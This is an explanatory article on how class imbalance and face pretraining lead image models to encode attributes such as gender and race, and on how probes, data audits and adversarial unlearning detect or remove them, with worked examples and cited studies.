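# Sensitive attributes in learned representations: how class imbalance puts them there, and how they are detected and removed

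## How a model trained to predict age comes to encode gender

A *representation* (or *embedding*) is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input and passes to its last part, the *final classifier*, which turns them into a prediction. A network that predicts a person's age group from a photograph might reduce the photograph to 512 numbers, from which its final classifier computes a score for "older". Age group is the *task label*, which is what the model is trained to predict. Gender is a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic that the prediction should not depend on or reveal. Even if developers give the model no gender labels, gender can often be read from the 512 numbers, and the age predictions can differ for men and women of the same age.

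Gender gets into the representation mainly through training data in which age and gender are correlated, or through earlier training on faces for a different purpose. Researchers disagree about whether to remove gender from the representation, balance the training data, or leave the representation unchanged and correct the predictions.

Withholding gender from the model achieves little. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features of the input usually predict the sensitive attribute, so deleting the attribute leaves the information in place. They call such features redundant encodings. A photograph of a face is an extreme case because it has no separate gender field to delete.

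### Two kinds of imbalance

*Class imbalance* means unequal numbers of examples across classes or groups, and the term covers two different problems. Suppose a training set has 900 men and 100 women, and half of each group is older. Gender then carries no information about age, but the network has few examples from which to learn how age shows in women's faces, so its predictions for women are likely to be worse. Now suppose the set has as many women as men, but most of the women are young and most of the men are older. Gender then helps predict age, so the network can reduce its training error by using it.

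Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call the first problem attribute imbalance and the second spurious correlation. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features (here, the real signs of age) plus attributes $a$ such as gender, and rewrite the probability of a label $y$ with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

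Gender enters through the middle factor. If women are mostly young in the training data, that factor is above 1 for "younger" and below 1 for "older" when the face is female. In the set of 900 men and 100 women, gender is no evidence of age, so the factor is 1 for everybody. Yang and colleagues expect lower confidence for women there too, but it must come from having too few women to learn from.

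Real datasets often have both problems, and datasets of celebrity faces are prone to the second. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) found that the women in photographs of actors tended to be younger than the men, and that age predictions erred in the same direction, too young for women and too old for men. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) noted that the label "attractive" mostly goes to young women in CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs used throughout this literature.

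When a model does worse on women, a shortage of women in its training set may not be the reason. In *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, Puc, Štruc and Grm tested three ready-made age estimators and found, on one test set, an average error of 7.0 years for men and 7.9 for women. The model with the widest gap (6.5 against 7.7 years) had the most balanced training set, with ten men for every nine women. Models trained on fourteen men for every ten women had smaller gaps. On a second test set the gap almost vanished. Puc and colleagues conclude that the gender ratio cannot explain the difference, and suggest makeup as a partial cause. However, they tested only three models, and a gender ratio doesn't measure how age and gender are related within the data, which is the imbalance that matters most for what follows.

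### A thousand faces

A hypothetical training set contains 1,000 faces, 500 older and 500 younger. The older faces are 400 men and 100 women, and the younger faces are 100 men and 400 women. The set has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the men are older, compared with 20% of the women. The difference between these two rates, 0.6, is the *association* between age and gender.

A rule that labels every man "older" and every woman "younger" is right for 800 of these faces. On a *balanced test set*, where each age group has equal numbers of men and women, the same rule is right half the time.

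A real network can also use actual cues to age, such as skin texture. Suppose one such cue indicates the right age group 75% of the time, for both men and women within each age group. The best classifier for the training data adds up the evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "older" to the probability of "younger". A male face contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and an "older" cue contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. A female face contributes −1.39, and a "younger" cue contributes −1.10.

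The classifier therefore goes by gender whenever gender and the skin cue conflict. A man with young-looking skin scores 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, a probability of 0.57, so the classifier calls him older. The skin cue changes the classifier's confidence but never its decision. The classifier is right 80% of the time in training but only 50% of the time on the balanced test set. The skin cue alone would be right 75% of the time on both.

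Now let the cue be right 85% of the time. It is worth 1.73, more than gender, and the decisions follow it. Accuracy is 85% in training and 85% on the balanced test set, for men and for women. Gender still moves the scores, however:

| Face | Score for "older", cue right 75% | Score for "older", cue right 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Man, cue "older" | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Man, cue "younger" | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Woman, cue "older" | 0.43 | 0.59 |
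| Woman, cue "younger" | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With the better cue, a man scores 0.96 and a woman with the same sign of age scores 0.59. Checking only the accuracy would not reveal this gap, but an age check that requires a score of at least 0.7 would pass every man with an "older" cue and no women.

### Why training picks up the easy feature

These figures describe the best possible classifier for the training data. A trained network can differ from it, and when it does, it tends to rely more on features that are easy to extract. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the training error. If a feature is already present in the output of the randomly initialised layers, the network can use it to reduce the error from the first steps. By the time several layers have learned to compute a harder feature, the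 network has already removed much of the error using the easy one.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what happens when an easy feature competes with a more reliable but harder one. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried a feature that a single layer of weights can extract. The other 16 carried a feature that a single layer cannot compute, because it depends on an exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two things is true). They fixed how often the hard feature matched the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's rate between 50% and 100%. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then measured how much the networks relied on each feature, using test data in which the other feature did not help predict the label.

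The networks used the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless for predicting the label, but they switched well before the two were equally reliable. When the easy feature predicted the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more, although by log-odds they should have clearly favored the hard feature (2.20 against 1.39). Once they stopped using the hard feature, it became difficult to read from the last hidden layer, whereas the easy feature remained fairly readable even when it had no connection with the label. The feature they favored was the one that was easier to read from the network before any training.

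Binary strings are very different from faces, and a second set of experiments in the same paper gave a contrasting result. These used pictures of coloured and textured shapes, in which one feature predicted the label perfectly and another only correlated with it. After training, the correlated feature was generally no easier to decode than in the untrained network, and often harder, unless the two features agreed at least about 90% of the time. Correlation with the label therefore does not by itself guarantee a stronger encoding. The risk that a model will encode a correlated feature is greatest when the genuine cues are unreliable or hard to extract, and cues to age in a photograph are often both.

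In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how much more heavily trained networks rely on a feature than the optimal classifier for the same data does. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network extracts it). Linear models stayed close to the optimum, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce excess reliance on the more available feature, and extra layers increased it. They also found the effect in faces. When they trained an image network to predict CelebA's "attractive" label and made smiling more and more predictive of it, accuracy on faces where smiling and the label disagreed fell much further than the optimal classifier's would have. If gender is more available than skin texture, a network trained on the thousand faces may therefore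 rely on gender more heavily than the 1.39 warrants.

There is also a mathematical account of why the majority pattern comes first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns across the training set, and the error along each pattern shrinks exponentially at a speed set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

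$$\langle v_i,\,y-f(t)\rangle=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\,y\rangle$$

Here $y$ is the labels, $f(t)$ is the network's outputs at time $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is four times another, the error for the larger one falls to a sixteenth of its initial value in the time the other error takes to halve. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that, other things being equal, patterns belonging to large clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. Of the thousand faces, the 800 older men and younger women form the large clusters, and the 200 people who contradict the gender rule form the small ones.

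The head start matters because the minority does not fully catch up in their analysis, because examples within a cluster vary. Suppose the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within every cluster is 1. Their formula then gives a weight of 0.29 to the direction of a cluster with 40% of the data and 0.09 to that of a cluster with 10%. With no variance, both directions get a weight of 1, regardless of cluster size.

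This result is consistent with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because the two papers use different standards for bias. Hermann and colleagues count a model as biased only if it relies on a feature more than the data justify. The weights that Lim and colleagues derive minimize squared error on the imbalanced data, much as 1.39 is the correct log-odds for the thousand faces, so they would not count as biased by that standard. Imbalance makes gender useful for predicting age, and nonlinear networks can rely on it even more if it is easy to extract. The proof by Lim and colleagues covers only linear networks, but their measurements on a standard image network, with bird photographs and with CelebA, fit it.

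An easy feature can also occupy more of the representation than its role in the predictions would suggest. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated features: a single input digit, and whether the sum of four digits was odd. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The parallel with an age model is loose, because these networks had to output both features, whereas an age model does not have to output gender. Still, the result means that a feature's prominence in a representation is a poor measure of how much the predictions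 depend on it.

### Pretraining on faces

Developers usually build an age model by taking a network already trained on a much larger collection of images, often to recognise individual people, and training it further on age. The earlier stage, called *pretraining*, can put gender into the representation even if the age data are perfectly balanced.

There is strong evidence that face recognition networks encode gender. Terhörst and colleagues trained a separate classifier (a *probe*) to predict attributes from the representations of two widely used networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, and tested it on people it had not seen. It identified gender in CelebA with 98.9% accuracy for FaceNet and 98.4% for ArcFace, averaged over the two genders so that the larger group could not dominate. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro et al., 2025) found that networks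 trained only to tell people apart placed men and women in visibly different regions of the embedding space. The training objective does not require this separation, since any arrangement that puts different people far enough apart would satisfy it.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPER* that some encoding of gender is unavoidable. When each person in a dataset has one gender label, gender is a function of identity, so a representation that determines identity with certainty must also determine gender. Real systems fall short of certainty, but the better they recognise people, the less their representations can conceal gender.

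Pretraining probably also determines which feature is easier to learn. Terhörst and colleagues could predict gender from FaceNet representations with 98.9% accuracy, but CelebA's "young" label with only 85.5%. Part of that difference may arise because "young" is a vague label. Still, an age model that starts from such a network begins with representations that predict gender almost perfectly and age much less accurately. In a similar situation, Hermann and Lampinen's networks used the easier feature even though it was less reliable.

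Finding gender information in an age model doesn't prove that the age data put it there, because it could also have come from pretraining, and the two sources are hard to tell apart afterwards. Alvi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on faces and kept its early layers fixed. They could predict gender with 99% accuracy even from the versions they trained to recognise head pose or ancestry.

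### Two criteria of fairness

Whether any of this harms anyone depends on what people do with the predictions. Suppose a website admits the people its model classifies as older. Write $\hat Y$ for the prediction (1 for "older"), $Y$ for the true age group and $A$ for gender. *Demographic parity* requires that the prediction be independent of gender, so that the site admits men and women at the same rate:

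$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1\}$$

*Equalized odds*, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires independence only among people with the same true label:

$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y\},\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

On the thousand faces, the best classifier with the 75% cue admits every man and no woman, so it fails both demographic parity and equalized odds as badly as possible. With the 85% cue and the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, it admits 85% of older people and 15% of younger people regardless of gender, which satisfies equalized odds. It still fails demographic parity, because it admits 71% of the men and 29% of the women. If the cut-off is raised to 0.7, it fails equalized odds as well, because it admits 85% of older men and no older women.

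Demographic parity is violated whenever a model selects women at a much lower rate than men, whatever the reason, so it suits cases where people distrust the labels or think the groups should share a benefit equally. Hardt and colleagues object that a model can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as the rates match, which can easily happen when women are scarce in the training data. A model that got every age right would also violate it, since 80% of the men are older and only 20% of the women are, so the two criteria can conflict.

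Equalized odds addresses unequal error rates between groups, such as when a model wrongly turns away older women more often than older men. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies it. But the criterion assumes the labels are true, which is reasonable for a date of birth and much less so for "attractive".

Both criteria depend only on predictions, labels and group membership. A network can therefore satisfy equalized odds even if its 512 numbers encode everyone's gender, as long as its final classifier doesn't use that information.

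## Detecting a sensitive attribute in a trained representation

Researchers usually test whether a representation encodes gender by training a probe on it, without changing the age model. The *leakage* of a representation is how well a probe can predict the attribute from it for people who were not in the probe's training data.

### The probing procedure

For an age model that turns each photograph into 512 numbers, the procedure is as follows:

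1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in it changes during the test.
2. Run photographs of people of known gender through it, and store the 512 numbers for each photograph.
3. Split the data by person, so that nobody has photographs in both the training set and the test set.
4. Train a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network.
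5. Compare each probe's test accuracy with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer. If 90% of the test faces are men, a probe that scores 91% has found almost nothing.
6. Shuffle the gender labels at random among the people, train the probes again, and repeat this many times.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to gender, so if all photographs of one person carry the same shuffled label, a probe can predict a test photograph's label only by recognising the person. A shuffled-label probe that reliably beats guessing therefore suggests that some people appear in both the training and test sets. If nobody does, the shuffled runs show how high a score luck alone can produce, which matters when the test set is small.

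Accuracy can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other, so many studies report the *AUROC* instead. For gender, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If the linear probe clearly beats the baselines, gender is very easy to extract from the representation. The final classifier in most networks is also linear, so it could use the same information, but only other tests can show whether it does. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, a linear final classifier probably can't use gender directly, but anyone who obtains the representations still can. If both probes fail, a larger probe or one trained on more data might still succeed, so failure is weaker evidence than success.

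Running the same probes on the pretrained network, before any training on age, gives a rough idea of how much of the gender information was already there.

More elaborate detectors also need baselines. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 13 methods for finding group differences in stored representations and tested 12 of them on artificial data. When the data contained no group difference, three of the 12 still reported one every time.

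### What a two-dimensional plot can establish

Many papers also plot the representations. The most common method, t-SNE, gives each representation a point on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours in the original 512 dimensions close together. Researchers then colour the points by gender. If men and women form separate patches, and still do when the settings change, most people's nearest neighbours share their gender, and a probe can almost certainly predict gender from the representations. The sizes of the patches and the gaps between them mean little, because t-SNE does not preserve large distances. With some settings, it also produces apparent clusters from random data.

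A representation can encode gender even when men and women are mixed in a plot of it. Suppose that the 512 numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that only the first differs by gender, averaging 4 higher for men. A linear probe that uses this number alone is right 98% of the time. But two people of the same gender are typically 32.0 apart, and a man and a woman are typically 32.2 apart. Since t-SNE works from these distances, the plot would probably look like a single cloud.

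Plots of an age model's representation can also be misleading. If 80% of the older people are men, a representation that separates older from younger people will appear to separate men from women, even if it encodes only age.

### Evidence that attributes are widely readable

The probes that Terhörst and colleagues trained on face recognition networks identified gender with more than 98% accuracy. Faces are an easy case, but networks trained for tasks with no obvious link to gender encode it too. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a linear probe. The probe predicted the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines the share of actual cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and guessing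 would give about 0.5.) The network encoded sex even though it was almost no help in predicting malignancy in their data.

The evidence from general-purpose image networks is more mixed. Cajas and colleagues took chest X-ray representations from seven pretrained networks, some trained on everyday pictures and others on medical images. Excluding the three methods that always report a difference, three to five of the remaining ten detected sex, and three or four detected age and race. On a second set of X-rays, only two or three did. The methods test for different kinds of difference, so they were unlikely to all agree, but these results are much less decisive than a probe with 98% accuracy.

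The best-known results concern race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. Their three main datasets held about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. For Asian, Black and White patients, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the dataset used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two datasets. Networks trained on chest CT scans reached 0.96 on new patients and at least 0.87 on outside data, and those trained on mammograms reached 0.81.

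The researchers then tried to explain how the image networks predicted race. Simple models that predicted race from body-mass index reached only 0.55, and models given the diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The image networks could still predict race in patients with no recorded disease, and after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, so differences in disease distribution may be part of the explanation.

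Attempts to find where in the image the cue lay also failed:

- **Filtering.** A low-pass filter keeps coarse shapes and discards fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on either kind of filtered image continued to predict race well until the filtering was severe. With high-pass filtering they succeeded even on images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays.
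- **Resolution.** The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or larger, and it was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Noise reduced it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- **Location.** The researchers divided the X-rays into a grid of nine patches. Removing any one patch made little difference, and in most cases a single patch was almost as good as the whole image. When they covered the regions that seemed to matter most to the network, the AUROC fell but remained at 0.67 or above.

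Gichoya and colleagues conclude that stripping race from medical images may be impossible. However, they trained whole networks to detect race, so they measured how much information about race the images contain, not how much a disease model retains. A representation cannot hold more of this information than its source image, but it can hold much less. They also discuss a conflicting result from Jabbour and colleagues, who retrained only the final layers of networks already trained on other chest X-rays. Those networks scored just 0.66 at detecting race on a set of 1,296 X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that reusing already trained networks lowered the score.

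The finding also may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied similar methods to ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but the models for race were less accurate and did not transfer well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the race models had picked up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

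### Why a successful probe can mislead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe for gender can succeed by using task features that correlate with gender. Among the thousand faces in the previous section, 400 of the 500 older people are men and 400 of the 500 younger people are women. If a representation contains only each person's true age group, a probe trained to predict gender from it will predict "man" for every older person and "woman" for every younger one, and will be right 80% of the time. The majority-class rate is 50%, and shuffled labels also give about 50%, so neither baseline reveals the problem. The same probe would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each age group.

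A probe for gender can give weight to age even when the representation also contains a perfect gender feature and age cannot improve the probe's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a representation with two separate parts, one that changes when the sensitive attribute changes and one that contains the task features. The first part alone separates the two groups perfectly. The probe is the linear classifier with the largest *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic training on separable data converges to the same classifier. If the task features also separate the groups among just those nearest examples, the largest-margin probe will give the task features some weight.

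A small example shows why. Describe each face by two numbers, a gender feature and an age feature:

| Group | Gender feature | Age feature | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Younger women | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Younger men | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Older women | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The gender feature alone classifies everybody correctly with a margin of 1. Giving gender and age equal weight also does so, but with a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. The trained probe therefore relies on age as much as on gender.

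The proof assumes a frozen representation whose parts do not mix, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The training examples contained no negation words such as "no" and "never", so the model did not need to encode negation for the task. The researchers then trained a probe to detect negation and varied how often negation and contradiction occurred together. When the two were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which correctly indicated that the representation did not encode negation. Accuracy rose with the correlation, although the language model had not changed. The pattern was the same with artificial sentences. In another test, the representation did contain the attribute, and the probe scored about 94.5% without any correlation and higher with it.

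Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score* to measure how far a classifier depends on the wrong feature. For a probe $f$, it is

$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}^{f}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the set of people who contradict the correlation, which for the thousand faces means the 100 older women and 100 younger men. $\mathrm{Acc}^{f}$ is the probe's accuracy on them, and $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of a clean probe, trained on people who all share one task label. A probe that uses only age gets all 200 wrong and has a score of 1. In the paper's experiments, the probes' scores rose as the correlation got stronger.

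This objection hardly affects the results above 98% for face recognition networks, because no plausible correlation between age and gender is strong enough for a probe to reach that accuracy from age group alone. Malignancy cannot explain the skin-lesion result either, since it had almost no connection with sex, although the probe might have used some other feature that differs between men and women. The objection matters most when the attribute and the task correlate strongly and the probe does only moderately well. Even then, it concerns what the representation encodes, not privacy, because a person who can guess gender correctly 80% of the time from stored representations has learned something about gender, whether directly or through a correlated feature.

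A simple check is to train and test the probe only on people in the same age group, which measures the information about gender in the representation beyond what the task label provides. However, a probe can still use age to predict gender if, for example, the men in the "older" group are on average 70 and the women 60.

### Auditing the data before training

Developers can also look for risky correlations before they train a model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration had published a tool for this, G-AUDIT, in *npj Digital Medicine*. Drenkow and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which extends the image method from *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023).

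G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the task label $Y$, measured as mutual information:

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For the thousand faces, the uncertainty about age group is 1 bit, and knowing a person's gender reduces it to 0.72 bits. The utility of gender is therefore 0.28, before G-AUDIT corrects for chance.

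*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. To measure it, G-AUDIT trains a network on part of the data and tests it on the rest, rotating the parts until every example has been tested. When the condition affects the image, as when a disease changes how the skin looks, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each task label. This is the same precaution as probing within one age group, and it prevents a network from predicting the attribute merely by recognising the disease.

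An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high. Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images and compared the scores with those of the linear probe on their trained malignancy network:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Linear probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
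| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The F1 scores of different attributes are not directly comparable, because the attributes have different numbers of categories. The year and the image size ranked as the greatest risks, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. For example, according to ICT&health, if a clinic that sees many cancer patients also places rulers in its photographs, a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer.

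Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm a utility as low as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial marker to the images, gave it the same utility as the real attributes, and trained a network. When they tested the network on images where the marker pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since the marker was perfectly detectable and its relation to the label was completely reversed.

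In the row for sex, utility and detectability were both low, yet the trained network encoded sex fairly well. A data audit can estimate how strongly training on a dataset pushes a model toward using an attribute, but it cannot detect what pretraining has already put into the network. An expert also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign.

### Missing attribute labels

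Probes and audits both require a record of the attribute, which many datasets lack. One remedy is to infer the attribute from other information. In the two sets of tweets that Kumar and colleagues used, annotators determined gender from the names and photographs on users' LinkedIn profiles, and an automatic method assigned race from users' words and locations. A probe trained on such labels may detect what they were inferred from, such as dialect, rather than the attribute itself.

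Other methods do not need attribute labels. GEORGE and Domino, which Cajas and colleagues describe, cluster similar representations and look for clusters where the model makes unusually many errors. A person can then inspect the images and may notice that one cluster consists mostly of older women. These methods can reveal groups that nobody thought to record. However, they can miss an attribute that barely affects the distances between representations, as t-SNE can, and they are not designed to find one that causes no errors. They are therefore better at finding groups on which a model performs poorly than at establishing that a representation is free of gender information.

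A probe needs labels only for an audit sample, but collecting even those can raise legal problems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary rules apply to them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

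An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, widened that exception. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the wider exception still covers sensitive data only when processing is "strictly necessary" for detecting and mitigating bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for that condition in January 2026, along with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), otherwise leaves the GDPR in place. A developer who wants to probe a model for race must therefore be able to justify collecting the labels, which is probably easier for a small audit sample than for an entire training set.

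## The case for removing the attribute during training

Supporters of this approach argue that a network cannot treat men and women differently if it cannot distinguish them. If the 512 numbers in a representation are statistically independent of gender, so is anything the final classifier computes from them, and the model satisfies demographic parity. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) adds that if the representation contains no information about gender, the final classifier cannot learn to use gender as a shortcut during training, however skewed the data are.

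This guarantee does not extend to equalized odds. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are older, and the representation contains only a skin cue that is right for 85% of men and 75% of women. The cue indicates "older" for half of each group, so it cannot be used to predict gender, but the model still makes more mistakes about women.

### Training against an attribute classifier

The usual method is *adversarial*, meaning that training pushes two parts of the system toward opposite goals. An age model already has an *encoder* (the layers that compute the 512 numbers) and a final classifier for age. Adversarial removal adds an attribute classifier, which predicts gender from the same 512 numbers. Training then alternates between two updates:

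1. Hold the encoder fixed, and update the attribute classifier so that it predicts gender better.
2. Hold the attribute classifier fixed, and update the encoder and the final classifier so that age predictions improve while gender predictions get worse.

The attribute classifier then adapts to the changed representation, and the cycle repeats. After training, developers discard the attribute classifier, so the finished model needs no gender labels.

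Write $h$ for the encoder, $c$ for the final classifier, $g$ for the attribute classifier, and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a classifier gives the true answer a high probability. For a face $x$ with age group $y$ and gender $a$, the two updates are

$$\min_{g}\;L\big(g(h(x)),a\big)$$

$$\min_{h,\,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(g(h(x)),a\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight hiding gender gets relative to predicting age.

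*Gradient reversal*, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, does both updates at once. It adds a layer between the encoder and the attribute classifier that passes the 512 numbers through unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The correction that improves the attribute classifier therefore pushes the encoder in the opposite direction. As *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) points out, this removes the need for alternating steps.

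The *confusion loss* keeps the alternation but changes the encoder's goal. Instead of making the attribute classifier wrong, it makes it undecided. If the classifier gives probability $p_k$ to each of $K$ possible answers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

which is smallest when every answer has the same probability.

The difference between gradient reversal and the confusion loss matters because a classifier that is reliably wrong still reveals gender. Suppose it gives the correct gender a probability of 0.1 for every face. Its cross-entropy is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for random guessing, so gradient reversal strongly favors this result, even though anyone could recover gender by reversing the answers. The confusion loss is 1.20 here and reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the classifier gives each gender a probability of 0.5.

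The two methods also differ in the strength of their gradients at the start of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the attribute classifier assigns to "man". For a man's face, the gradient from gradient reversal is proportional to $1-p$, and the gradient from the confusion loss is proportional to $p-0.5$. At $p=0.99$, these factors are 0.01 and 0.49. Gradient reversal is therefore weakest when the classifier can easily predict gender from the representation, as it can in a network pretrained on faces.

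Gradient reversal and the confusion loss seem to work about equally well, and better together. Kim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Ordinary training reached 75.0% accuracy, gradient reversal 83.6%, the confusion loss 85.3%, and the combination 89.4%. With the colours swapped, both methods reached 78.1%, and the combination reached 86.1%.

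### Unlearning gender in an age model

Alvi and colleagues applied the confusion loss, with a weight of 0.1, to photographs of actors, and trained the attribute classifier to convergence before each update of the encoder. Their version can unlearn several attributes at once, each with its own dataset, so photographs labeled for age need no other labels. For ancestry, they collected 14,000 images of people from four broad regions.

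The age labels came from actors' online profiles and contained many errors. The researchers ran 150,000 photographs through a commercial face analysis service and kept the 60,000 where the service's estimates matched the recorded gender and were within ten years of the recorded age. They grouped ages into bands, mostly of five years, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right band or a neighbouring one. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in every band.

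The ordinary model erred too young for women and too old for men, so its predicted ages had different distributions for the two groups. Alvi and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Unlearning gender reduced the divergence from 0.049 to 0.027, while accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%.

The loss in accuracy was small, but more than half of the divergence remained. Accuracy also fell slightly more for women (78.4% to 77.4%) than for men (79.4% to 78.9%), so the accuracy gap widened from 1.0 to 1.5 points even as the predicted ages moved closer together.

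The gains were much larger when the training data were extremely skewed. The researchers reversed the task and trained networks to predict gender, using only women up to 30 and men over 40. On the balanced test set, the ordinary network was right 70% of the time, often mistaking older women for men and young men for women. Unlearning age raised accuracy to 86%. When the training data instead contained only older women and young men, unlearning age raised it from 62% to 82%. In both cases, age did not help predict gender on the test set, so the network lost nothing useful by unlearning it.

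A third experiment unlearned three attributes at once. These are the results for gender:

| Network trained to predict | Task accuracy, before and after | Accuracy of reading gender, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.99, 0.56 |
| Ancestry | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.51 |
| Head pose | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.57 |

Only the age network lost accuracy. It lost five points, compared with less than one when gender was the only attribute to unlearn. Other attributes were sometimes harder to remove. Accuracy in predicting ancestry from the pose network fell from 0.88 to 0.39, still well above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

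Alvi and colleagues also plotted the age network's representations with t-SNE. Men and women formed separate regions before unlearning but not after. The researchers took the initial separation as evidence that the network had learned the bias in its training data. But gender was just as readable from the pose and ancestry networks, so the separation could also have come from the networks' shared pretraining on faces.

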